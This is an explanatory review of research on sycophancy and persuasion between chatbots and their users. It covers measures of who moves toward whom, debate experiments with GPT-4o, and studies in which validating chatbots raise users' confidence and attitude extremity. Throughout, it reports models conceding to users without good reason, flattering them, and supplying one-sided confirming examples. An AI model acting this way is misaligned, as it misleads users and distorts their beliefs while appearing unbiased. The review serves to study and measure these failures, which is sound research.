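# Sycophancy and persuasion as opposite directions of belief change between AI models and their users

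## What it means for a model to move toward the user, or to move the user

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that learn to produce text by predicting it. People discuss politics, medicine and their own plans with these chatbots, and when a user and a model disagree, either one's view can change during the conversation. Sycophancy is a model's shift toward a user's view because the user holds it, beyond what the user's evidence warrants. Persuasion is communication that moves another party's belief toward a chosen position, by good arguments or bad ones. In the cases discussed here, that party is usually the user.

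Suppose a user opposes a plan to charge drivers for entering the city centre, and the model, asked for its view, supports the charge. The user replies that the idea is ridiculous and that anyone who lives there can see it. In one version of the conversation, the model answers that this is a fair point and that the charge does look like a mistake. It has adopted the user's position even though the user offered scorn and no argument. In another version, the model asks what bothers the user most, learns that it is the cost to people who work nights, and points out that the plan lets drivers in free after eight in the evening. The user then changes their mind and supports the charge. Both versions end in agreement, so a researcher who recorded only that fact could not tell whether the model or the user had changed position.

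The usual explanation for why a model moves toward the user is its training. A model that has only learned to predict text does not yet behave like an assistant, so developers put it through post-training, which shapes how it behaves in conversation. In a common form of post-training, people compare responses and mark the ones they prefer. Developers use those judgments to build a reward model, which scores responses, and then adjust the chatbot until its responses score well. Approval training is post-training of this kind. It rewards responses that people rate highly, regardless of how those responses affect their beliefs. If raters prefer responses that agree with them, the chatbot is trained to agree. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, attribute the over-agreeableness of chatbots partly to training on human feedback.

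### Sharing out the gap

Telling the two conversations apart takes four numbers. Let the user and the model each rate the charge from 0 (firmly against) to 10 (firmly for), once at the start and once at the end. Write *u*0 and *m*0 for the starting positions of user and model, and *u*1 and *m*1 for the final ones. User movement is the change from *u*0 to *u*1, and model movement is the change from *m*0 to *m*1. Dividing each by the distance that separated the parties at the start gives the share of the gap that each of them closed:

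$$\text{user's share} = \frac{u_1-u_0}{m_0-u_0} \qquad \text{model's share} = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0-u_0}$$

Suppose the user moves from 2 to 3 and the model moves from 8 to 5. They started 6 points apart. The user closed one sixth of that gap by moving 1 point toward the model, and the model closed half of it by moving 3 points toward the user. The remaining 2 points are one third of the original gap. These three fractions always add up to one.

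So both movements can occur in a single conversation. A study that measured only the user here would report that the model was modestly persuasive, while one that measured only the model would report a large concession. A share can also be negative or greater than one. For example, a user who reacts against the argument and drops from 2 to 1 has a share of minus one sixth.

When the parties start in agreement, the denominator is zero and the formula has no value, even though agreement can itself strengthen a user's belief. When they start only slightly apart, a careless rating can change the shares a lot. If the gap is 1 point, a user whose rating happens to shift a point toward the model's between two questionnaires has closed the whole gap. People's ratings also drift without any conversation with a model, so a user's share shows persuasion only when compared with a group that had no such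 conversation. And because the formula uses only the starting and final ratings, it leaves out the order of events. A model that concedes early and wins the user over later can get the same shares as one that wins the user over and then backs down.

In *BASIL*, a framework for measuring sycophancy, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) treat a model's "beliefs" as the probability estimates it gives when asked. They don't claim that these estimates match any internal state. The model's ratings, *m*0 and *m*1, can be read the same way, as records of what the model expresses.

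Psychologists faced the problem of one-sided measurement long before chatbots existed. In *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, Latane and Wolf (1981) reviewed two bodies of research that had developed separately. Conformity studies placed a real participant among a majority of confederates, people who follow the experimenter's script. Minority influence studies used confederates as the minority and observed the majority. Confederates can't change their minds, so each design could detect influence in only one direction. Latane and Wolf wrote that nobody had investigated whether influence could run both ways at once. Tests of language models can have a similar limitation. A sycophancy test that feeds the model a prewritten opinion has no user who could be persuaded, and a persuasion trial that questions only the human participants doesn't measure whether the model changed its position.

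### Movement with and without a good reason

A model's share of one half does not by itself show sycophancy. The user in the example may have mentioned that the last bus leaves the centre at seven, so evening workers can only get home by car. That is a reason to support the charge less, and a model that ignored it would be a worse adviser.

Another innocent explanation is that a model told what to argue is returning to its default position, the view it expresses when nobody has told it what they think or what to argue. Its assigned position is the view it has instructions to defend. Suppose the model's default rating of the charge is 4, and an experimenter instructs it to argue for 8. If it ends the conversation at 5, it has moved toward the user, but it has also moved most of the way back to its default. We can't tell from one conversation which explains the change. It can help to run a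 second conversation with the same instructions and a user who starts at 10. If the model moves to 5 again, away from this user, then it was returning to its default, and the user's opinion had little effect.

In the simpler case of a model with no assignment, researchers have tried to isolate the effect of the user's opinion by comparing prompts with and without it. Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, define sycophancy as a change in the model's answer that the user causes by stating a belief. Agreement alone does not count, since the model might have given that answer anyway. They took multiple-choice questions that included a user's opinion, made a copy of each without the opinion, and measured how much more the model favoured the option matching the user's opinion when that opinion was present. They aim for a difference of zero.

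People's opinions often carry information, so a sensible listener shifts a little on learning that somebody holds one. Zero shift is the right target only if the user knows nothing relevant. Atwell and colleagues raise this objection to earlier measures and try to meet it with a control. They asked a model each question under three conditions. In the neutral condition, the prompt contained some evidence and nobody's opinion. The third-party condition added that a person with a randomly chosen first name believed a certain outcome would occur. In the user condition, the user stated that belief instead, using "I believe". The questions were about how an unfinished conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether a culture would find an action acceptable.

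The shift from the neutral to the third-party condition estimates what anybody's opinion is worth to the model. The further shift from the third-party to the user condition is what the opinion gains by being the user's own, and that remainder is the measure of sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues express it in log-odds, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the outcome:

$$\text{user effect} = \log\frac{p_{\text{user}}}{1-p_{\text{user}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{third party}}}{1-p_{\text{third party}}}$$

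Controlling for the effect of a stranger's opinion greatly changes the results for some models. When the researchers asked directly for a probability, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini shifted by 0.398 on average between the neutral and user conditions, but 0.323 of that shift also appeared when the opinion was a stranger's, leaving a user effect of 0.075. If these figures are natural log-odds, a model starting at 50% would move to 58% with the stranger's opinion and 60% with the user's. Meta's Llama 3.2, a very small model with one billion parameters, hardly responded to the stranger, but its user effect was 1.163, enough to move it from 50% to about 76%. Without the stranger condition, both models would have seemed sycophantic, even though most of GPT-4o-mini's shift had nothing to do with who held the opinion.

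The pattern is more reliable than the exact effect sizes. When the researchers sampled five estimates per question instead of one, the small Llama's user effect fell from 1.163 to 0.350, while GPT-4o-mini's stayed at 0.079. The third-party condition is also an imperfect baseline. Atwell and colleagues expected it to hint at the user's leanings, since a user who quotes only one side may well favour it. In that case, subtracting the baseline removes some real sycophancy. The comparison could also overstate sycophancy, because a user asking about their own negotiation may know more than a stranger and deserve more weight. The researchers tested mostly small models, up to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and no live user took part, so the experiment measures only the model's change in belief.

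A second measure in the same work is relevant to the phrase "beyond what the user's evidence warrants". The researchers asked each model how likely the outcome was before the evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome were true or false. They could then use Bayes' rule to calculate what the model should conclude given its own estimates. If a model starts at 40% and considers the evidence twice as likely when the outcome is true, it should end at 57%. If it has overshot to 65%, a user's opinion that pushes it up to 72% increases its error. If it has only reached 45%, the same pressure reduces its error by lifting it to 52%. When GPT-4o-mini had overreacted to the evidence, a sycophantic shift raised its error by 0.097 on a probability scale, and when it had underreacted, the shift lowered its error by 0.104. Deferring to the user can therefore reduce a model's error even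 when the model defers for a bad reason.

None of these measures captures social sycophancy, which consists of validation, softening and praise that protect the user's self-image, whether or not the model agrees with the user on the question itself. A model that calls the user's objection thoughtful but still rates the charge at 8 has a share of zero.

### Do the two directions draw on the same abilities?

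In the opening example, the model persuaded the user by finding out what the objection was. It used listener modelling, which means inferring what the other party believes, wants or will object to, and using that to choose what to say. A model that aims to please the user needs this skill just as much. Pleasing and persuading also both depend on framing (the choice of terms, values or context in which to present a claim) and rapport (the listener's sense of being liked, understood and on good terms with the speaker). This overlap is the basis for the *shared-skills hypothesis*, that what helps a model agree with users also helps it persuade them. If it holds, training that makes a model better at pleasing people should also make it better at persuading them.

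In a study of human groups, *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, Hollander (1958) proposed that leaders can both follow their group's norms and change them because they do so at different times. A newcomer who meets the group's expectations and shows competence builds up "idiosyncrasy credit", a stock of good impressions that lets a member deviate to some extent before the group imposes sanctions. Deviations and poor performance reduce this credit, and a member who has none left loses their place in the group. A member with enough credit can break with the common expectations or lead the group to revise them. Hollander also thought that rising in a group requires perceiving accurately what others expect and being ready to change one's behaviour accordingly, which is similar to listener modelling.

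Applied to a chatbot, this would mean that early agreement makes a user more willing to listen to later disagreement. The paper supports that idea less than it first seems to, because it presents a theory with no experiment of its own and concerns groups whose members deal with one another over time. Many conversations with a chatbot are short and involve one person. Credit also gives a member permission to differ from the group, and Hollander warned that a member with plenty of it need not become influential. He also expected competence to count for more than being liked in a group built around a task, so a user who wants a correct answer may give a chatbot little credit for being likeable.

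The *interference hypothesis* holds that learning to agree weakens the ability to argue. It comes from an experiment in *Influence of a Consistent Minority* (Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux, 1969). Four real participants and two confederates looked at blue slides and named the colour aloud. When both confederates called every slide green, the participants answered "green" significantly more often than a control group did. When the confederates wavered, their effect was minimal. *Moscovici et al. (1969)*, a teaching summary, reports that over 36 slides, 8.42% of answers were green with the consistent pair and 1.25% with a pair who said green 24 times and blue 12 times.

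Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, explained the result by arguing that people who never budge appear to have a clear view and to be committed to it, which leads the majority to check whether they might be right. By this reasoning, a model that yields whenever a user pushes resembles the wavering confederates and lacks the consistency that would have made the user reconsider. The relevant trait is susceptibility, which is how readily a model gives up its position when someone argues or pushes against it.

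The effect was small, however, with more than nine in ten answers still "blue". The confederates were also wrong, so the experiment shows that consistency can sway people even toward a false view. It did not test whether listeners would credit a machine with commitment as they would a person.

The experiment also suggests that a rating the user gives in front of the persuader can miss a change that appears afterwards. Participants who had kept saying "blue" in the group were more likely than the others to call borderline colours green when later tested alone. Moscovici and Personnaz conceded that this might have been a habit of using the word "green" rather than a change in what people saw. They ran a new experiment on the after-images that coloured slides leave behind and found a shift among the 18 women who faced a supposed minority view, but still called the phenomenon more suggestive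 than established.

Hollander advises conforming in the opening minutes of an argument, while Moscovici advises holding firm. A speaker could do both by being agreeable about everything except the point in dispute. A model would then need to build rapport without becoming susceptible to the user's views, and it is an open question whether approval training can produce that combination. A proper test of whether yielding interferes with persuasion would change how readily a model yields and then measure how well it persuades. Atwell and colleagues did the first part by training the small Llama to prefer estimates consistent with its own stated probabilities, which reduced its user effect from 1.163 to 0.408 when it was asked directly. Their experiment had no persuasion task, so it cannot show whether the steadier model would have argued better.

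The *independence hypothesis* is that how readily a model gives in to users is unrelated to how far it can move them. It is the hardest of the three to establish because a lack of correlation can have more than one cause. Approval training might make a model better at reading its listener but also more likely to give in under pressure. If these two effects on its persuasiveness were about equal, they would cancel out, and the result would look like independence even though both of the other hypotheses were true.

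## A debate experiment that measured both the human and the model

Choosing between these hypotheses requires experiments that follow both the user and the model through the same conversation, and few exist. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, ran one with 266 American adults recruited online. Each participant got one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Participants rated how far they agreed with a proposal, spent at least ten minutes with the opposing view, and then rated the proposal again.

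The experiment randomly assigned participants to one of three groups, which encountered the opposing view in different ways. A control group read one static statement against their position and could look things up on the web. Another group debated the topic with a standard chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and had to send it at least five messages. The third group debated with a personalised version of the same model. Its instructions included a short profile based on the participant's demographic details, personality ratings and general attitudes. They also included the participant's initial rating, their confidence in it and their written reasons.

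GPT-4o was instructed to start out strongly agreeing or strongly disagreeing with the proposal, whichever opposed the participant's view. It was also told that "you may evolve your stance based on compelling points the user raises", which makes it a different opponent from a model instructed to keep its position.

### Two positions on one scale

Participants answered on a 9-point scale, which the researchers compressed to 5 points by merging neighbouring answers (1 and 2 became 1, 3 and 4 became 2, 5 became 3, 6 and 7 became 4, and 8 and 9 became 5). A change from 8 to 9 therefore counts as no movement, while a change from 7 to 8 counts as a full point.

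GPT-4o's instructions set its starting position, which was always at one end of the scale. The researchers checked a sample of 100 of its opening arguments, and all of them took the intended side. To measure its final position, they gave it the transcript after the debate and asked for a final rating, a confidence level and a supporting argument. Participants never saw this question.

That final rating is a rough measure. Two people and another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, judged what position 50 of the closing arguments expressed, and GPT-4o's own rating exactly matched the majority view in 66% of cases. The two people also disagreed with each other fairly often, so part of the mismatch comes from the difficulty of placing a hedged argument on a 5-point scale.

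The averages below are all on the 5-point scale. The control group's gaps are estimates from Jiang and colleagues' regression.

| Group | People | Human change | Model change | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static statement | 83 | 0.747 | 0 | 3.415 | 3.439 |
| Standard chatbot | 84 | 0.869 | 1.190 | 3.464 | 1.714 |
| Personalised chatbot | 82 | 0.927 | 1.476 | 3.537 | 1.646 |

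The group sizes add up to 249, but the paper gives the total as 259. A February version, *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), has the same discrepancy. The regressions compare the groups in pairs and use 167, 165 and 166 people, which fits a total of 249, so 259 is probably an error.

The average change in people's positions was 0.122 points larger after debating the standard chatbot than after reading a statement, and 0.179 points larger after debating the personalised one. Neither difference was statistically significant. The model's position shifted by a large and highly significant amount in both debate groups. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the humans barely shifted, while the model moved substantially toward them.

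They also sorted the pairs by who had done more to close the gap:

| Outcome | Standard | Personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Gap narrowed, mostly through the model | 44 | 45 |
| Gap narrowed, mostly through the human | 22 | 14 |
| Gap narrowed, both equally | 3 | 5 |
| Sides swapped, mostly through the human | 1 | 6 |
| Sides swapped, mostly through the model | 1 | 0 |
| Gap did not narrow | 13 | 12 |

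The model accounted for most of the belief change in slightly more than half of all debates, and the human did in about a quarter. The human share is hard to reconcile with the idea that the humans barely changed their beliefs.

### What the average change leaves out

The human figures are averages of *absolute* change, which ignores direction, so they can't show persuasion by themselves. If one participant moves a point toward the model and another moves a point away from it, the average absolute change is 1, though the average change toward the model is zero. People who answer a little differently the second time also add to the figure.

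The gap figures roughly show which way the humans moved. In the control group, the model stayed at its end of the scale, so only the humans could change the gap, which widened by 0.024. On average, these participants ended up almost exactly as far from the opposing statement as they had started. They changed position by an average of 0.747, but their moves toward the statement and away from it nearly cancelled out.

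In the standard chatbot group the gap narrowed by 1.750 points. The model started at the end of the scale, so any move it made was toward the participant's side, and those moves averaged 1.190. The humans must have supplied the rest:

$$\text{net user movement} \;\geq\; (3.464 - 1.714) - 1.190 = 0.560$$

It is a minimum because, when two parties move past each other's positions, the gap between them shrinks by less than the total distance they moved. The same calculation gives at least 0.415 for the personalised group. The standard chatbot closed about 34% of the average gap and the humans at least 16%.

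Reading a static statement produced no net movement in people's opinions, while a conversation moved them about half a point toward the model, from a starting gap of about three and a half points. The average absolute change was similar in both groups because the static statement moved people in both directions, while the debates moved them mostly toward the model. The significance tests on human opinion used the absolute figures, so they could easily miss an effect of this kind.

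The calculation uses published averages, so its margin of error can't be worked out without the individual ratings. Participants also gave their final ratings straight after the debate, so the half-point change may not have lasted. The experiment is only weak evidence that people resist a chatbot's arguments, because even on the absolute measure, the 95% confidence intervals for the added human change reach 0.46 points for the standard chatbot and 0.54 for the personalised one. The control group had also read an opposing argument, so those comparisons measure only what a conversation adds to reading.

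### Why the model moved

Several things besides sycophancy could also have produced the model's 1.190-point change. One is a return to a default position. Jiang and colleagues chose topics with reasonable arguments on both sides. If GPT-4o would have rated most of them near the middle of the scale without an assigned side, then starting it at an extreme put it far from its default. On average, it still ended on its assigned side, slightly closer to "agree" or "disagree" than to neutral. Either a return to a moderate default or concessions to the user could explain that result. Other researchers have measured a pull toward the default stance in dialogues between language models, on subjects from climate change to music.

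The design could help test whether the model is returning to its default view or mainly giving way to users. On each topic, the model could be assigned to agree in some debates and disagree in others, depending on the participant's opinion. Suppose GPT-4o mildly favours GPS trackers by default. If it is returning to that view, it should drift a long way when assigned to oppose trackers in a debate with a supporter, and much less when assigned to favour them in a debate with an opponent. If it is mainly giving way to users, the two drifts should be about equal. Three or four debates per topic are too few to make this comparison for any single topic, but researchers could ask GPT-4o for its unprompted view on all 50 topics and then pool the results.

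A model that still holds its extreme position can't rate itself as more extreme, so any error in its rating also counts as movement toward the user. The control group can't correct for this because the model there wrote one statement and had no conversation, which made its change zero by design. Models can drift even without an opponent. In *From Drift to Coherence*, language models answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, and their beliefs drifted during the early repetitions. A better baseline would have GPT-4o open with its assigned position, talk for ten minutes to a user who asks neutral questions, and then rate itself.

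Finally, some of the model's shift in position may have been what a fair-minded debater would do. Participants most often tried to persuade the model with logical argument, and its instructions invited it to respond to compelling points. Jiang and colleagues suggest a related interpretation, that the model behaved less like a flatterer than like an opponent who is too easily persuaded by strong opinions. To separate deference to the user from response to the arguments, an experimenter could attribute the same arguments to a stranger, as Atwell and colleagues did with bare opinions, and measure how much of the shift remains.

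### Did personalisation amplify both movements?

If the shared-skills hypothesis is right, personalisation should increase the shifts in both the human's and the model's beliefs, because the model starts with information about its listener. Jiang and colleagues report that it did.

Their evidence for the human side is that 0.179 is slightly more than 0.122, but the standard errors are 0.186 and 0.174, so the difference is not meaningful. The net movement calculated above points the other way, at 0.560 for the standard chatbot and 0.415 for the personalised one. These are minimums, though, and the personalised group had more pairs that swapped sides, so its true figure could be the larger. The counts are also inconclusive. With personalisation, debates in which the gap narrowed mainly through the human fell from 22 to 14, while swaps led by the human rose from 1 to 6. Together, these account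 for 23 of 84 debates with the standard chatbot and 20 of 82 with the personalised one. The participants in the six swaps changed their minds dramatically, but there are too few of them to support a general claim. Much larger persuasion trials, discussed later, also find that personalisation has a small effect.

The evidence looks stronger on the model's side, where the average change rose from 1.190 to 1.476. But the tests compare each chatbot with the control group, whose change was zero, and supporting the claim requires comparing the two chatbots with each other. A rough comparison using the published means and standard deviations gives a difference of 0.286 with a standard error of about 0.17, which is suggestive but falls short of the usual threshold for significance.

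If the difference is real, tailoring may not be the cause. The personalised model knew the participant's opinion and the reasons for it before the debate began, while the standard model had to learn them from the conversation. The personalised model was therefore also exposed to the user's view for longer. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving one model only the portrait and another only the opinion.

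### Which messages came before a change

To see what triggered the shifts, the researchers had GPT-4.1 read the debates turn by turn. For each message, GPT-4.1 labelled the persuasion strategies used, from a list of ten that earlier researchers had devised for charity appeals, and judged whether the other party's reply showed a change of stance.

Participants' strategies for persuading the model had almost identical success rates. The model changed after 41% of logical appeals, 40% of emotional appeals and 40% of personal stories. In one debate, over whether high schools should require community service, a participant said they had started volunteering to fulfil a requirement and then fell in love with it. The model replied that the story showed how a requirement can spark a passion. These percentages don't show that personal stories worked better on the model than logical appeals, although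 Jiang and colleagues single out stories as the most likely trigger of change on both sides.

To study how the model changed people's opinions, the researchers looked only at the 73 participants who reported a change. In this group, a change followed 83% of the model's questions about relevant organisations or sources, 50% of its logical appeals and 45% of its general questions about what participants thought. One participant warmed to the proposal after the model asked what they would require of an outside body monitoring online age checks and they listed their conditions. Participants called messages that used a personal story persuasive half the time, more often than any other kind. One participant found such a message persuasive but kept their opinion, after the model built its reply around examples they had given earlier.

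These rates are unreliable, partly because selecting people who changed their minds raises every rate on the human side. A change of stance also counts in either direction, so a message that hardened somebody's opposition would still count as effective. The strategy labels are unreliable too. One of the researchers checked a sample and rejected 30 of the 61 labels that GPT-4.1 gave to human messages and 37 of the 106 it gave to the model's.

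It is also hard to decide what counts as a change in the model's position. In a debate about location data, a participant said it felt dystopian to have every movement sold. GPT-4o answered that it understood the concern and that such collection can feel intrusive, and the classifier recorded a shift toward the participant's view. The model may have shifted, or its reply may have been social sycophancy, a sympathetic remark that left its position unchanged.

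Both the humans and the model changed their stance less often as the debates went on. The rate of change fell by 1.6 percentage points per turn for humans and 1.1 for the model. Jiang and colleagues infer that people are flexible early in a debate and then settle on a position. But only some participants continued past 20 turns, and they may have been the more stubborn ones, which could explain some of the decline.

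### What the participants noticed

After the debate, participants rated how similar the model's initial position had been to theirs and how much they and the model agreed at the end, both on a 9-point scale. Participants perceived much less convergence than Jiang and colleagues measured, and the researchers worry that users will overlook how far a chatbot moves toward their views.

The size of that discrepancy depends on whether the control group's result is subtracted. Control participants reported that the model had come about 1 point closer, although on average neither they nor the model had moved. With that point subtracted, participants who debated the standard chatbot perceived a convergence of 2.3 points, or 29% of the scale, while the measured gap had closed by 44% of its own scale. Without the subtraction, the perceived figure is 42%, almost the same as the measured one. Subtracting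 is reasonable, since the extra point looks like a quirk of the questions, but the finding is less solid because it depends on that choice. Neither question measured how far participants thought the *model* had moved, so they could notice the convergence and still be wrong about who had produced it.

Participants' memory is a more telling problem. They answered both questions at the end, and those who had debated the standard chatbot remembered its initial position as about 1 point closer to their own than the control group did, even though both groups had started equally far from the model. After ten minutes of debating an opponent that softens its position, people may forget how firm it was at first and so underestimate how much it moved.

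Participants didn't find the chatbots especially sycophantic. On a scale from 1 to 9, the average rating was 4.6 for the standard version and 4.4 for the personalised one, both below the midpoint. Jiang and colleagues emphasise that at least half of each group gave a rating of 5 or higher, but they treat 5 as neutral. The personalised model's average shift was larger, but participants didn't rate it as more sycophantic.

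### Newer models and longer contexts

In November 2025, another group of researchers reported how far models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, shift their stated beliefs as a conversation gets longer. They had one model discuss moral dilemmas and borderline safety requests with another model that took the opposing view, and compared the first model's answers before and after. OpenAI's GPT-5 shifted its stated belief in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds. The figure rose to 72.7% when the opponent concentrated on supplying facts and data, and to 65.7% when it appealed to empathy. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 shifted much less, partly because it often refused the safety requests outright and then argued that they were harmful.

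These percentages aren't comparable to the 1.190 points. They measure how often a model switched between two options, and the researchers wrote the dilemmas to have no obviously correct answer, so a small change in leaning could be enough to flip the choice. There was also no human whose opinion could change in return. However, this experiment does help with one doubt about the debates with GPT-4o, because its instructions didn't give the model a position to defend. That makes a return to the default a much less likely explanation for the shifts.

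The researchers also tested whether the models acted on their new opinions. They described a situation, asked the model what it would do, and classified the decision. The persuasion technique made no significant difference to these decisions. Claude Sonnet 4, which had been hard to persuade, changed its decisions about as often as GPT-5 did. When the opponent invoked respected leaders, for example, the rates were 43.9% for Claude and 41.1% for GPT-5. A final rating like the one GPT-4o gave after each debate may therefore be a poor predictor of what a model would do.

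The models also read long political texts without debating anyone. xAI's Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers on political issues after reading authors from the opposing side. In a follow-up with fewer texts and topics, the researchers blacked out the sentences most relevant to each topic. Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts, whether they were complete or had 200 relevant sentences blacked out. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell from about 17% to 7%, but with 30 answers per condition, that is a difference of three answers. The models had no opponent to please, and the arguments on the topic seemed to make little difference to Grok 4's answers. Some of GPT-4o's movement in the debates could also come from a general tendency to drift toward views that take up much of the conversation, such as those a participant repeatedly argues for.

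## When agreement itself changes the user's beliefs

Jiang and colleagues always started GPT-4o on the opposite side from the participant, so their debates can't show what happens when the two already agree. Many conversations do begin in agreement, or reach it after one reply because the model adopts the user's view, and the user's beliefs can still change after that. Someone who rates the driving charge at 2 out of 10 may talk to a model that also dislikes it and come away at 1, or stay at 2 and feel much surer. The model has then changed the user's mind by agreeing, a possibility left out when sycophancy and persuasion are treated as opposite directions of belief change.

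### How agreeable examples mislead a careful reasoner

Batista and Griffiths treat sycophancy as a problem of sampling. Their user is trying to discover a pattern in the world, has seen some initial data *d*0, and gives each possible hypothesis *h* a probability. The user picks one hypothesis, *h*\*, with a probability equal to their belief in it, and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would ignore *h*\* and supply a new example from the real process. A sycophantic one supplies an example, *d*1, of the kind that would turn up if *h*\* were true. The user takes it for independent evidence and applies Bayes' rule:

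$$p(h\mid d_0,d_1)=\frac{p(d_1\mid h)\,p(h\mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'}p(d_1\mid h')\,p(h'\mid d_0)}$$

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. In a guessing game, the true rule is that all three numbers in a sequence are even. A user who has seen 2-4-6 gives 60% to a narrower rule, "even numbers that rise by two", and 40% to the true one. Under the narrow rule every sequence rises by two, while under the true rule, let's say, one in ten does. The user names the narrow rule and the chatbot offers 8-10-12. The user's belief in the narrow rule becomes

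$$\frac{0.6\times 1}{0.6\times 1+0.4\times 0.1}\approx 0.94$$

A second example of the same kind raises the user's confidence in the narrow rule to 99%. The chatbot hasn't lied, since 8-10-12 fits the true rule, and the user's arithmetic is correct. But the user is wrong about how the chatbot chose the example. If the user knew that the chatbot would offer a sequence rising by two whatever the true rule was, they would learn nothing from 8-10-12 and stay at 60%. Nine times in ten, an unbiased chatbot would have shown a sequence like 8-2-20, which eliminates the narrow rule.

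In a hypothetical group of 100 users with these beliefs, 60 name the narrow rule and end up 94% sure of it. The other 40 name the true rule, so the chatbot draws their examples from all even sequences. On average, 36 of them see a sequence that refutes the narrow rule, while the other four see one that rises by two and also end up 94% sure of the narrow rule. So 64 users have become surer of the wrong rule and 36 have ruled it out, but the average belief in the narrow rule is still exactly 60% (0.64 × 0.9375).

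Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general. Averaged over the hypotheses that users name and the examples they receive, belief in any hypothesis is the same after the exchange as before it:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h\mid d_0,d_1)\right]=p(h\mid d_0)$$

It follows because the overall probability that the chatbot shows a given example is the same sum as the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel. The proof doesn't require users to have confirmation bias, but it does require them to name hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. If all 100 users named whichever rule they thought more likely, they would all name the narrow one and end at 94%, moving the group away from the truth.

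The user in this model may keep returning with the same idea. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes another model of an ideal Bayesian user, in which each validation leads the user to propose a bolder version of the original hunch, which the chatbot also validates. This second model comes closer to explaining how a belief grows more extreme, while Batista and Griffiths mainly explain how the user grows more certain of it.

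### The rule-discovery experiment

To test the prediction, Batista and Griffiths adapted a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. They recruited 557 people online, showed them all the sequence 2-4-6, and asked them to work out the rule behind it in conversation with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. As in the illustration, the rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants stated their best guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, the chatbot gave them a new sequence. The study used five versions of the chatbot. Of the 557 participants, 504 gave a final rule.

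| Version | What its instructions asked for | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Even-number sequences from a fixed list | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Even-number sequences that break the participant's rule | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Enthusiastic validation, with nothing about which sequences to show | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Even-number sequences that fit the participant's rule | 8.4% |
| Default | Only to run the game | 5.9% |

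The gap between the random and default versions is large, at 23.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 34.0). The random version also lost more participants, with 16.1% giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming version. If the same share gave no final rule, and all of them would have missed the correct one, the random version's discovery rate would drop to about 25%, still well above the default version's. The comparisons that Batista and Griffiths had planned in advance gave weaker results. The default version did 8.2 points worse than the disconfirming one, which was significant on a one-sided test (p = .043), but the 5.7-point gap between the confirming and disconfirming versions was not significant. The disconfirming version may have helped so little because a sequence chosen to break a rule is also a selected sample. In their example, 2-8-14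 refutes "rises by two" but is evenly spaced, so a participant might replace one narrow rule with another.

The effects on confidence were much clearer. Confidence rose by an average of 9.5 points with the confirming version and 5.4 with the default, and fell by 20.6 with the disconfirming version and 56.8 with the random one. People who used the confirming version and never found the rule still became 10.5 points more confident.

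Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default chatbot behaves like one instructed to confirm participants' guesses. They support this with an equivalence test, but the test allowed discovery rates to differ by up to 11.9 percentage points, which is generous when both rates are below 10%. Similar effects could also have different causes. A model that continues 2-4-6 with 8-10-12 out of habit, whatever the participant has said, would mislead people in the same way without being sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths list a tendency toward coherent continuations as one of four possible explanations. Hiding the participant's guess from the default chatbot would show whether its choice of sequences depends on the guess.

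### One-sided facts in political conversations

People usually give up a guess about numbers more easily than a view on gun control. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political attitudes with 3,285 people. The paper was still a preprint and had not been peer reviewed when *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) described it in January 2026.

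In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a version instructed to validate their view, another with a version instructed to challenge it, and a third with GPT-4o without special instructions. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated their attitude and certainty before and after the conversation. According to Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, the validating chatbot raised attitude extremity (distance from a neutral view) by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The challenging chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly raise extremity, although the researchers had expected it to.

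These effects are small, and they come from chatbots instructed to be sycophantic. A further experiment with 1,019 participants extended the design to GPT-5 and to the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

The last experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, separated the facts a chatbot supplies from the validation it offers. When both chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the validating one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the challenging one. The challenging chatbot may have caused some of this difference, since facts against a person's view can make their attitudes less extreme. When neither chatbot supplied facts, Iyer reports no difference. Validation mostly made the conversation more enjoyable, which fits a spoken debate experiment, discussed in the next section, that found no link between social sycophancy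 and opinion change.

The result fits the sampling model, in which a biased selection of evidence is enough to mislead a user, even without praise. Rathje and colleagues' participants also thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. This fits the model too, because a user in the model goes wrong by assuming that nobody has selected the examples, and the participants seem to have made roughly that assumption about a chatbot that took their side.

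### Being told you were right in a quarrel

Social sycophancy can even contradict the user's words. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and a model that replies that the user did what was right for them. A researcher who compared only stated positions would record this reply as disagreement.

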